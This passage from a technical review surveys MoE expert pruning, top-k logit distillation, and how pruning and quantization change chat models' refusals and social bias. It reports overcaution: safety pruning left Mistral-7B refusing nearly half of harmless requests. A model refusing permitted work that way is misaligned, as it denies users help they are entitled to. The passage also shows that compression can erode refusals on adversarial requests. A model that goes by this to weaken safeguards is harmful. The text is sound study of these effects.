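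On Mixtral, MESA kept only 63% of the original average accuracy, compared with 98% for REAP. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's more specialised experts, and argue that MESA suits models whose routers spread tokens very evenly. Their own results for Gemma don't fit this explanation. MESA worked well there, although Gemma's router spreads tokens less evenly than Mixtral's, at about 69% of the maximum entropy.

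The failure may have more to do with what MESA measures, which is only how much the router uses an expert, not the size of the expert's output. Another method with the same limitation kept 60% of Mixtral's accuracy, while removing experts at random kept 81%.

MESA also depends on its list of domains, so it can't protect a skill that nobody has listed. In the invented example, it saves D only because the list includes charts. The self-generated calibration text that Xu and colleagues used for ordinary pruning has the same limitation.

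### Rarely used and rarely needed experts

Whether a model needs an expert depends on what errors removing it would cause and how much users care about them. Counting tokens measures only how often the router picks the expert, which depends on the text passing through the model.

In an extreme case, Ali and colleagues found that ranking DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts by frequency would remove one expert that the model collapses without. Researchers use the term "super experts" for the few experts that produce the very large activations the rest of the network relies on. This is another reason two selections that share 86% of their experts can produce very different models.

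Rarely used experts can also be valuable in less dramatic ways. One scoring rule that Kim and colleagues tested averages the router's probability for an expert over only the tokens sent to that expert. This favours specialists that the router selects for few tokens but assigns a high probability on those tokens. After distillation, models built from these experts were about three points more accurate than models built from the most frequently used ones.

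Conversely, a frequently used expert may be easy to replace. The most used experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were often similar to one another, so keeping all of them wasted space. Accuracy rose by about two more points when Kim and colleagues also rewarded differences between the selected experts.

The expert for charts is harder to classify because its importance depends on the user. It is rarely used or needed when someone only asks about photographs, so removing it saves memory without making the model worse for them. An accountant may need it more than any other expert in the layer, but its score on a set of photo captions would be the same for both users.

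A developer who doesn't know what users will need can keep every expert and quantize them all instead. Ali and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal file size. With general calibration text, storing all the experts in 3 bits scored 1.3 points higher on OLMoE and 1.7 higher on Moonlight than removing a quarter of them and storing the rest in 4 bits, mostly because it preserved more knowledge. But when they calibrated both approaches on maths problems and tested them on GSM8K, removing experts scored 4.3 points higher on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 2.6 higher on Moonlight.

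## Distillation when the teacher's unlikely tokens are cut off

Rare behaviours can get lost in distillation because developers seldom store the teacher's full outputs. Those outputs include a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the training text, and the vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. With a Qwen model, a 1,000-token text produces about 150 million numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models*. Storing the full outputs for the C4 dataset would take about 260 petabytes even with a small vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025).

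Most developers therefore store a short list of tokens for each position. A top-k list has the $k$ most likely tokens, and a top-p list has the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that, for the teacher Qwen3-8B, the 256 most likely tokens take up 1,536 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for the whole vocabulary.

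Storing the list also means the teacher has to run only once. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3.2 billion weights on the top 100 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. Each training step took 29% less time than with the teacher running alongside, and the average training loss was nearly identical.

### What the best-fitting student learns

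Let $q_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$, $p_i$ the student's, and $S$ the list. The discarded mass $m$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to tokens outside the list. The kept probabilities add up to only $1-m$, so the usual recipe renormalizes them, which means dividing each by $1-m$. The student's target is then

$$t_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i}{1-m} & \text{if } i \in S \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

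The student minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i t_i \log p_i$. This equals a constant plus the KL divergence from $t$ to $p$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best-fitting student therefore matches the target exactly, including the zeros. The gradient with respect to the student's raw score $z_i$ is $p_i - t_i$. For a discarded token, $t_i = 0$, so the gradient is $p_i$. This is always positive, so every training step pushes that token's score down.

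Suppose the teacher gives five tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and only the top $k=3$ are kept. (Top-p with $p=0.9$ would keep the same three.) The discarded tokens hold 0.05 of the probability, so the kept probabilities are divided by 0.95, which gives targets of 0.632, 0.263, 0.105, 0 and 0. Each kept probability rises by about 5% of its original value. The student is trained to push the other two towards zero, but it can't reach zero because its softmax gives every token some probability.

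Ryskulov and colleagues don't renormalize, but their loss still pushes down the probabilities of the discarded tokens. Its gradient is $(1-m)p_i - q_i$ inside the list and $(1-m)p_i$ outside it, exactly $1-m$ times the gradient above. The best-fitting student is the same, but positions with more discarded mass count for less.

If the recipe also renormalizes the student's probabilities over the list, the loss compares only the ratios between kept tokens, which are 12:5:2 in the example. A student with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 fits perfectly, but so does one with 0.24, 0.10 and 0.04, which puts the remaining 62% of its probability on tokens outside the list.

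Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, split the full KL divergence into three parts, which makes the difference between the recipes clear. With $m'$ for the student's probability outside the list, and the subscripts $S$ and $T$ for the distributions renormalized inside and outside it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = (1-m)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_S\|p_S) + m\,\mathrm{KL}(q_T\|p_T) + \left[m\log\frac{m}{m'} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-m'}\right]$$

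The three terms compare the teacher's and student's relative probabilities for tokens inside the list, their relative probabilities for tokens outside it, and the total probability each model gives to tokens outside it. Renormalizing both models' probabilities over the list keeps only the first comparison. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) also keeps the third, by storing the top 64 tokens plus one entry for the total probability of all the others.

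| What the loss compares | Best-fitting student in the example |
|---|---|
| The whole vocabulary | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Teacher's renormalized list with student's whole vocabulary | 0.632, 0.263, 0.105, 0, 0 |
| Both models renormalized over the list | First three in the ratio 12:5:2, any total outside the list |
| List plus one entry for the rest | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, and any split of the remaining 0.05 |

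Storing the teacher's last hidden state preserves its full output, because a language model calculates all its token probabilities from this much shorter list of numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing this state and rebuilding the full output during training. For Qwen3-8B, the state takes up 8,192 bytes per position, about five times as much as a top-256 list. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

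### The cost in average loss

*Distillation Scaling Laws* tested students of 198 million to 1.82 billion weights on shortened lists of the teacher's token probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Compared with using the full distribution, keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss on new text by 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which is 12% higher perplexity. Keeping only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability raised the loss by 0.13 nats, or 14% higher perplexity.

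The averages don't show how the extra loss was distributed across tokens. If 2% of the tokens in real text fell outside the lists and accounted for the whole 0.11 nats, the loss on each would be 5.5 nats higher. The student would give those tokens about 1/245 of the probability that a student trained on the full distribution gives them.

Adding ordinary training on real text almost closed the gap in average loss with full distillation. With 70% of the weight on the top-128 lists and 30% on predicting the actual next token, the gap was within 0.01 nats. Real text contains the discarded tokens, so training on it stops their probabilities from falling to zero.

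But a small increase in average loss can still come with a large error on unlikely tokens. In the five-token example, suppose that real text follows the teacher's probabilities. The combined targets are then 0.622, 0.259, 0.104, 0.012 and 0.003. A student that matched these targets would have an average loss only 0.026 nats above the teacher's, but it would give the discarded tokens just 30% of their correct probability.

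Cutting the teacher's distribution down to its single most likely token distorts the student's confidence. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, students trained this way were overconfident on real text, while students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated.

Ghita and Desai prove that a top-k list captures more probability than any other list of the same length. But its errors always go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many positions. A 2025 method called Sparse Logit Sampling instead draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and weights them so that the training gradient is correct on average. In a simple version with 50 draws per position, a token with probability 0.01 would be missing 61% of the time. When it came up once, it would get a weight of 0.02, and over many positions its weight would average 0.01.

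Students trained on tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution performed about as well as students trained with full distillation, and the method used very little storage. Khanbayov and Kurban cite this work as evidence that top-k students, which learn only from the teacher's k most likely tokens, never fully catch up with full distillation and have less reliable confidence.

Random draws don't remove the bias by themselves. Google distilled its Gemma 3 models using 256 tokens per position, drawn according to the teacher's probabilities. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and renormalizing those of the sampled tokens, with no correction for how likely each token was to be drawn. Without that correction, likely tokens get too much weight, because they are almost always in the sample and unlikely ones seldom are.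 But with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and 256 draws, the typical error may be small. Ghita and Desai also tried uncorrected draws and saw no consistent advantage over top-k lists on a reasoning benchmark.

### When probability outside the list grows

Many recipes renormalize both models, so they don't push discarded tokens to zero. Khanbayov and Kurban show what such a loss leaves out. If $h$ is the student's last hidden state, the gradient of the full loss is

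$$\nabla_h L_{\text{full}} = \nabla_h L_{\text{list}} + \left(m\,\Delta_q - m'\,\Delta_p\right)$$

The model computes each token's raw score by multiplying $h$ by that token's output vector. $\Delta_q$ is the average output vector of the kept tokens minus that of the discarded tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and $\Delta_p$ is the same difference weighted by the student's. Training on only the kept tokens never computes the part in brackets. This part is small if both models put little probability on the discarded tokens, but it can grow if the student's share $m'$ rises, and the loss does not push that share back down.

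One experiment distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a model with a billion weights, using only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position and no training on the actual next tokens. The teacher put 2.2% of its probability outside those 256 tokens. After 500 steps, the student put 7.8% there, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary. Adding ordinary next-token training lowered the first student's figure to 5.4%. Much of the extra probability went to common word fragments such as "re" and "un", which were unlikely in that context but aren't rare in the language.

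Cutting off the teacher's unlikely tokens had a modest effect on held-out text, and it was not always harmful. Perplexity was 12.15 with the top 256 tokens and 11.66 with the full output. In two other pairs of Qwen models, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens did slightly better than those trained on the full output. The choice of teacher and student mattered more than $k$, the number of tokens kept. It changed the KL divergence from the teacher by a factor of 1.9, while raising $k$ from 64 to 1,024 changed it by a factor of 1.13.

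The damage was far greater with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Khanbayov and Kurban found that keeping only the teacher's top 100 tokens raised the KL divergence from 0.59 to 4.03 at positions where the teacher was unsure, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 where it was fairly sure. When a position has many plausible continuations, more of the probability falls outside the top 100, and probably more of the unusual but correct continuations do too.

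Huang and Wei (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* how this can keep getting worse. As the student's probability outside the list rises, it picks more tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The text then becomes unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's guidance less reliable. They compared top-16 lists with the same lists plus one entry for all other tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 (mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

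| Student | MATH500: top 16 | MATH500: with extra entry | ARC: top 16 | ARC: with extra entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 77.9% | 23.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 50.8% | 10.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.8% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.6% |

Guessing would score about 25% on ARC, so a score of 10% suggests that the Llama student often failed to give a usable answer. The damage extended to common abilities and was not limited to rare ones. Huang and Wei saw the probability of tokens outside the list rise when the student was much weaker than the teacher and the list had at most about 64 tokens. The extra entry largely prevented this rise, even though it contains no information about which unlikely tokens to prefer.

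### Fifteen tokens on reasoning traces

Ghita and Desai give the best evidence that short lists can be harmless. They measured Qwen3-4B's probabilities at 905 million positions in chat responses with written-out reasoning, excluding the first position of each response. The 15 most likely tokens had at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of these positions. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on lists of different lengths, renormalizing both models' probabilities.

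With 15 tokens per position, the student scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4% for full distillation. On GPQA Diamond the scores were 36.2% and 35.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful on 198 questions. The short token lists also didn't measurably lower MMLU-Pro scores when the researchers distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B, or when they trained on answers without reasoning.

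These scores don't show that 15 tokens are enough to pass on a teacher's abilities. All the distilled students did worse on MMLU-Pro than the original Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained extensively. Ghita and Desai attribute the drop to the training text, since full distillation caused it too. But if the student's ability on this test came mostly from earlier training, the equal scores mean only that short lists did no extra damage to it. The tests also always used the student's most likely next token, so errors among its less likely tokens could affect the result only indirectly.

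Short lists caused some students to omit the closing tag that reasoning models write between their reasoning and their answer. When the researchers distilled a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights into one with 9 billion, students trained with lists of 13 and 26 tokens didn't write the tag, so the benchmark could not score them. With 131 tokens, the student scored about the same as with full distillation. Early Qwen students often had the same problem, so Ghita and Desai added the opening and closing tags to every Qwen list by hand. The successful 15-token runs therefore used up to 17 tokens per position.

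Responses in this training set average about 1,700 tokens, and each has only one closing tag. The tag is therefore rare among tokens, but its loss had an obvious effect because every response depends on it.

Small amounts of discarded probability also add up over a long response. At 6.6% of positions, or about 110 per response, more than 1% of the teacher's probability was outside the top 15 tokens. At 1% of positions, or about 17 per response, more than 10% was outside. Based on these figures and the share of positions where between 5% and 10% was outside, a teacher sampling tokens according to its own probabilities would pick at least three from outside the top 15 in an average response. Most would be harmless choices of wording, but one could begin a different argument or correct an earlier mistake.

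*ResOPD* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to correct the bias during on-policy training. It adds a correction only when the student picks a token outside the list, which is rare at any one position but happens many times in a long batch of text.

### Missing tokens, prompts and continuations

Cutting the list is only one of the ways in which distillation can leave out something rare. The remedy depends on what is missing.

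| What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens cut from the list | An unusual but correct surname | Longer lists or corrected random draws |
| Prompts absent from the training set | Any question in Amharic | More varied prompts |
| Continuations that the teacher never wrote | A warning that it adds to one answer in 1,000 | More answers to each prompt |

If no prompt calls for a behaviour, even the teacher's full output may contain little information about it. A calibration set that lacks some kinds of input has the same kind of gap. A student can sometimes learn despite this gap. The student that Hinton and colleagues trained without any threes could still learn about them from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Keeping only the one or two most likely digits would have removed many of these probabilities, so cutting off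 unlikely tokens may make missing prompts more harmful.

When the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, that text may not include the teacher's rare continuations. If the teacher adds a certain warning to one answer in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no such warning about 37% of the time. Storing the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary at each position would only partly help, because the student could learn that the warning's first word has a small probability, but the rest of the warning would still be missing from the training text.

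Random sampling gives each continuation the right share on average. If the developer generates the text with a top-p cutoff, the cutoff excludes the same unlikely tokens every time, and sampling more answers can't bring them back.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied successive models, each trained on text from the previous one. The models first lose information about the tails of the original distribution, and later produce much less varied outputs that bear little resemblance to it, which the paper calls model collapse. Finite samples are the main cause, because a continuation missing by chance from one generation's text is hard for the next to recover.

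An idealised case shows why repeated distillation is so damaging. Suppose each model exactly copies the frequencies in a random sample of the previous model's output, and a continuation starts with a 1% share. Its share drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. Since the average share remains 1%, the continuation has a 99% chance of disappearing. A single distillation is only one round of this process, and a developer can limit the loss by returning to the original teacher or adding real text.

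### From cut tokens to changed behaviour

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, traced a change in behaviour to one missing token. They used two teachers to train a Qwen model with 9 billion weights to decide whether to use a software tool or reply directly. One teacher specialised in tool calls and the other in direct replies, and each provided its top 32 tokens for its own type of example. They then renormalised both the student's and the teacher's probabilities over those 32 tokens.

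On prompts that needed a direct reply, the top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability, but the token that starts a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of those prompts. The teacher gave that token an average probability of about six in 100 million. The student gave it a much higher probability, and nothing in the loss corrected this directly. The other teacher ranked the token first on every tool prompt tested, so training pushed the student to call tools, with almost nothing directly discouraging it.

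The researchers then put the missing token back into the direct-reply lists with the teacher's exact score:

| Training lists | Unneeded tool calls | Needed tool calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's top 32 | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Token restored at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Token restored at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Teacher's and student's top 32 combined | 7.4% | 87.0% |

Restoring the token only at the start of a reply hardly helped, because the student began with ordinary text and called the tool later. Restoring it everywhere removed about three quarters of the unneeded calls. Adding a different token with a similar teacher probability reduced them only to 13.3%, so the improvement didn't come simply from having a longer list. Restoring the token everywhere also made the student miss more necessary calls. Combining the two models' top tokens was a compromise that didn't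 require knowing in advance which token mattered, but it made each training step 16% slower.

This is strong evidence that cutting a token can change what a student does, even when the teacher gives that token almost no probability. The total probability the teacher gives to the cut tokens is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because the student may overuse a token that the teacher almost never uses. However, the behaviour that suffered was common rather than rare. The direct-reply teacher almost always avoided tool calls, and the student learned this less well.

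The evidence for rare behaviours is much weaker, because the failures observed were in common ones. The lost closing tag was needed in every response, and Huang and Wei's student models failed at ordinary questions. None of these experiments compared obscure facts with famous ones, or minor languages with major ones. A direct test would train matching students on short lists of the teacher's likeliest tokens and on the full vocabulary, then check which of the teacher's common and rare facts each had learned. It would also need to sample many answers to each question, since a student can keep the right top choice while losing the less likely alternatives.

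## Refusals and social bias in compressed chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid judging people by stereotypes. Ordinary users seldom test either behaviour, and calibration text drawn from the web contains few examples of either. If compression destroys whatever the calibration text omits, a model could lose its refusals but keep its general ability. The margin argument suggests that refusals of the most obviously dangerous requests would survive, because a model trained on thousands of refusals may refuse such requests with great confidence, and changing a confident answer takes a larger error.

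### Refusals compared with other abilities

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and tested six abilities. Their safety test has 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. The score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts the model refuses and the share of harmless prompts it answers, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. The table shows how much of each score remained after subtracting the score expected by chance.

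| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B (2 of 16 layers removed) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (7 of 28 removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0% | 0% |
| Maths problems | 7% | 0% |
| Writing valid JSON | 6% | 4% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% |
| Safety | 39% | 37% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% |

All four models kept more of their safety performance (29% to 64%) than of their function calling and maths (at most 7%). The tests differ in difficulty, because a reply counted as a refusal if one of 27 stock phrases appeared near its start, whereas a maths answer needs a chain of correct steps. As with common and rare facts, the format of the answer may explain part of the difference. The loss of safety was still severe. Without the correction for chance, retention would have looked much higher, at 75% for Llama and 80% for Qwen.

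### Fewer harmful answers from a broken model

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, used a finer measure. They gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a chat model that also reads images, and had another language model sort the replies into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

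| Version | Refused | Complied | Incoherent | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 36.4% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% | 34.6% |

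Refusals fell slowly up to 30% sparsity, and then the model began to produce nonsense. At 50% sparsity, it refused far fewer harmful requests than the original. It also complied with fewer, 56.1% instead of 61.0%, but only because more than a fifth of its replies made no sense. When it wrote something coherent, it was more likely to comply than the original. A model in that state would presumably fail on many harmless requests too. A developer who counted only harmful answers would miss all this and think that pruning had made the model safer.

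Other scoring methods have the opposite problem and make a broken model look more dangerous than it is. A program that looks only for refusal phrases, as in Dhoka and colleagues' test, will count gibberish as compliance.

By 30% sparsity, the model had lost about a fifth of its refusals, but 96% of its replies were still coherent, so refusals declined before basic fluency. It is less clear whether they declined before other abilities. Elluru and colleagues also removed half the weights from the image-processing parts of a smaller LLaVA model, which kept 87% to 88% of its accuracy on three sets of questions about images. The 13-billion-weight model kept only 56% of its refusals at 50% sparsity, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. The original model was also a weak starting point because it already complied with most of the harmful requests.

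Refusals did not seem to depend on a small group of components. Elluru and colleagues pruned half the weights in only the 30 components that most influenced refusing. The model still refused 32.5% of the requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned 30 random components. Like rare tokens, refusals seem to depend on parts the model also uses for other things.

### Refusals as calibration text

If pruning damages refusals because the calibration text omits them, adding refusals should help. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using Wanda to remove half the weights from two Llama chat models. They calibrated once on general instructions with anything related to safety removed, and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each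 model failed to refuse. The adversarial test uses requests altered to get past refusals and differs in other settings, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Model and calibration text | Plain requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 16% | 9% |
| Pruned with general instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Pruned with refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1% | 1% |
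| Pruned with general instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Pruned with refusals | 1% | 4% |

On plain requests, pruning did little harm with either calibration text. On the adversarial requests, calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage. This fits the results for code and maths, where matching calibration text protected a skill. It also fits the margin argument, if adversarial requests leave the model less certain that it should refuse.

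With 100 requests, a gap of about ten points is only just larger than chance would explain. The calibration refusals answered requests from the same collection as the test, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. The general instructions contained no safety examples, which makes the contrast as large as possible. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, favouring one skill in the calibration text weakened some of the model's other abilities, and a calibration set made entirely of refusals could do the same.

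### Pruning to remove unsafe behaviour

The dependence on calibration text can also be turned to good use. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, prune a model in order to make it safer. They collect the model's own safe and unsafe replies and calculate a Wanda-style score for every weight on each set, counting only the tokens of the replies. They then divide one by the other:

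$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a high $I$ is much more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. The program uses the unsafe replies to choose which weights to remove, rather than which to keep. It removes weights with a high $I$ a few at a time, checks the effect on both kinds of reply, and stops after removing about 3% of the model's weights.

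| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (reads images) | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

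The reduction in unsafe replies is large and clearly not due to chance. For Mistral-7B, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe replies was 18.0% to 27.8% before pruning and 0.3% to 2.3% after it. Usefulness fell by 0.8 to 1.4 points, and Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. Si and colleagues call the loss of usefulness minimal, which understates it. Pruning seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as better at avoiding harm.

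The gradual search was essential. When the researchers instead removed 3% of the weights in one uniform pass, usefulness fell sharply to 2.70 and 11.2% of replies were still unsafe.

### Refusals after quantization

Quantization usually does less damage than pruning, but studies of its effect on safety disagree. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks. The versions came from four methods that quantize a finished model and two that include quantization in training. One benchmark was their own set of 1,067 questions chosen by people, and human raters assessed 4,268 of the answers.

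Both approaches could make a model less safe, and no method was best across all the benchmarks, models and levels of precision. At each precision, the methods designed for it did best, such as AWQ at 4 bits and AQLM at 2 bits. A method's safety at 4 bits is therefore a poor guide to its safety at 2 bits.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-resafe* that every quantization technique they tested reduced safety, and that methods applied after training reduced it most. They varied the calibration data as well as the technique, and propose repairing the quantized model to restore the original's level of safety.

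Chhabra and Khalili suggest why quantization might be safer than pruning. A chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Compressed models still had such a direction. In quantized models it came from the same layer and token position as before, but in most pruned models it came from a different layer or position. However, this change doesn't reliably indicate how many refusals a model has lost. Llama 3 lost more of its refusals when the calibration text consisted of general instructions than when it consisted of refusals, even though the direction's source changed layer only with the refusals.

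### Rounding error and random noise

Quantization changes every weight slightly, and any other change of that size might affect refusals too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to separate the effect of quantization from that of other changes of the same size, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. A stress test used 562 harmful requests, and another test used 400 deceptively worded ones. A language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

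Kaya first measured how much the results vary when a model barely changes. In the stress test, storing the weights in 8 bits left the models' predictions almost unchanged, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the requests. Many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny disturbance could change an early word and then the rest of the reply. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A single changed answer is therefore no evidence that quantization has weakened a model's refusals.

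At 4 bits, the verdict changed on 8% to 19% of the requests, and two of the models also showed a net shift. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies more often in the stress test (24.2%, up from 18.0%), and Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer of the deceptive requests (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test. The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, which gave an estimate of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

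Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests written in the same deceptive style, but hardly changed on plain harmless requests, so the model had not become better at recognising harm.

To find out what caused the two shifts, Kaya treated quantization as an error $E$ added to the original weights $W$ and built other versions of each model:

$$W' = W + aE$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the quantized model, and setting $a=-1$ reverses the sign of every error. Six more versions had random errors of the same size. Three were made by shuffling the real errors and three by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

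| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with the opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift comes from the particular pattern of rounding errors, not just their size. The results count against the simpler theory that any disturbance of this size pushes a given model the same way. They are weaker evidence that rounding errors affect behaviour differently from random errors of the same size. The six random errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The rounding errors changed it by −10.3, only about 1.8 standard deviations from the random errors' average, so a seventh random error might have had as large an effect. Reversing the sign of the rounding errors also reversed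 the shift, but a random error would do the same if behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the error.

So quantization affects refusals differently in each copy, and may raise or lower them. This would explain why earlier audits disagree. Results differed between 4-bit methods even for the same model. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies by 4.8 points, about as much as plain rounding, but Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format, did not. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which no Q4_K_M file changed refusals by more than 3 points, while some other formats changed them by up to 57.

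Neither a copy's general quality nor its shift along the refusal direction predicted whether its behaviour would change. With its rounding errors halved, Llama made almost the same predictions of ordinary text as the original, but its rate of compliance with deceptive requests was still 5.8 points lower. The real rounding errors moved the activations along the refusal direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged.

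### Bias that changes without changing the total

A quantized model can keep its refusals and still treat people differently. Tech Policy Press's *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* describes tests of bias in several quantized models. The models still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so they kept passing the usual safety checks.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten chat models in five ways and compared individual answers from the 50 quantized versions with the originals' answers on 13 bias benchmarks. Even where the total bias score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and 21% on a set of conversations, had flipped between biased and unbiased.

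The 21% figure depends on a program that classifies free text as harmful or safe. When Hua and colleagues checked this program, only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported on some benchmarks were real, so the flip rates on those benchmarks are upper limits. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. For a question with $K$ possible answers, the researchers measured uncertainty as

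$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$. This is 1 if all the answers are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. With two answers at 95% and 5%, it is about 0.29. Answers with $H$ above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time, and on most benchmarks fewer than 2% of those below 0.33 did. On a benchmark about stigmatised groups, where the models were almost certain that they couldn't tell, fewer than 1% of answers changed. Confidence protected this cautious behaviour, as the margin argument predicts.

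Total scores changed less often. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of them changed significantly, and bias was about as likely to fall as to rise. Precision mattered more than model size. Storing weights in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the totals, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods, while models with 14 billion weights were no more stable than much smaller ones.

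The changes also differed between social groups. Averaged over all the models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. Hua and colleagues also report extremes of −14.1% and +18.6%. The first comes from Qwen2.5-14B and the second from a model with half a billion weights, although they describe both as occurring within the same model.

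### Stereotypes in pruned models

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three chat models and asked them 12,148 multiple-choice questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might ask which is forgetful. The correct choice is always "unknown", and the other two choices are the person who fits the stereotype and the person who doesn't. The table shows the results for models pruned with Wanda, using C4 as calibration data.

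| Model | Perplexity: original → 50% pruned | Stereotyped answers: original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

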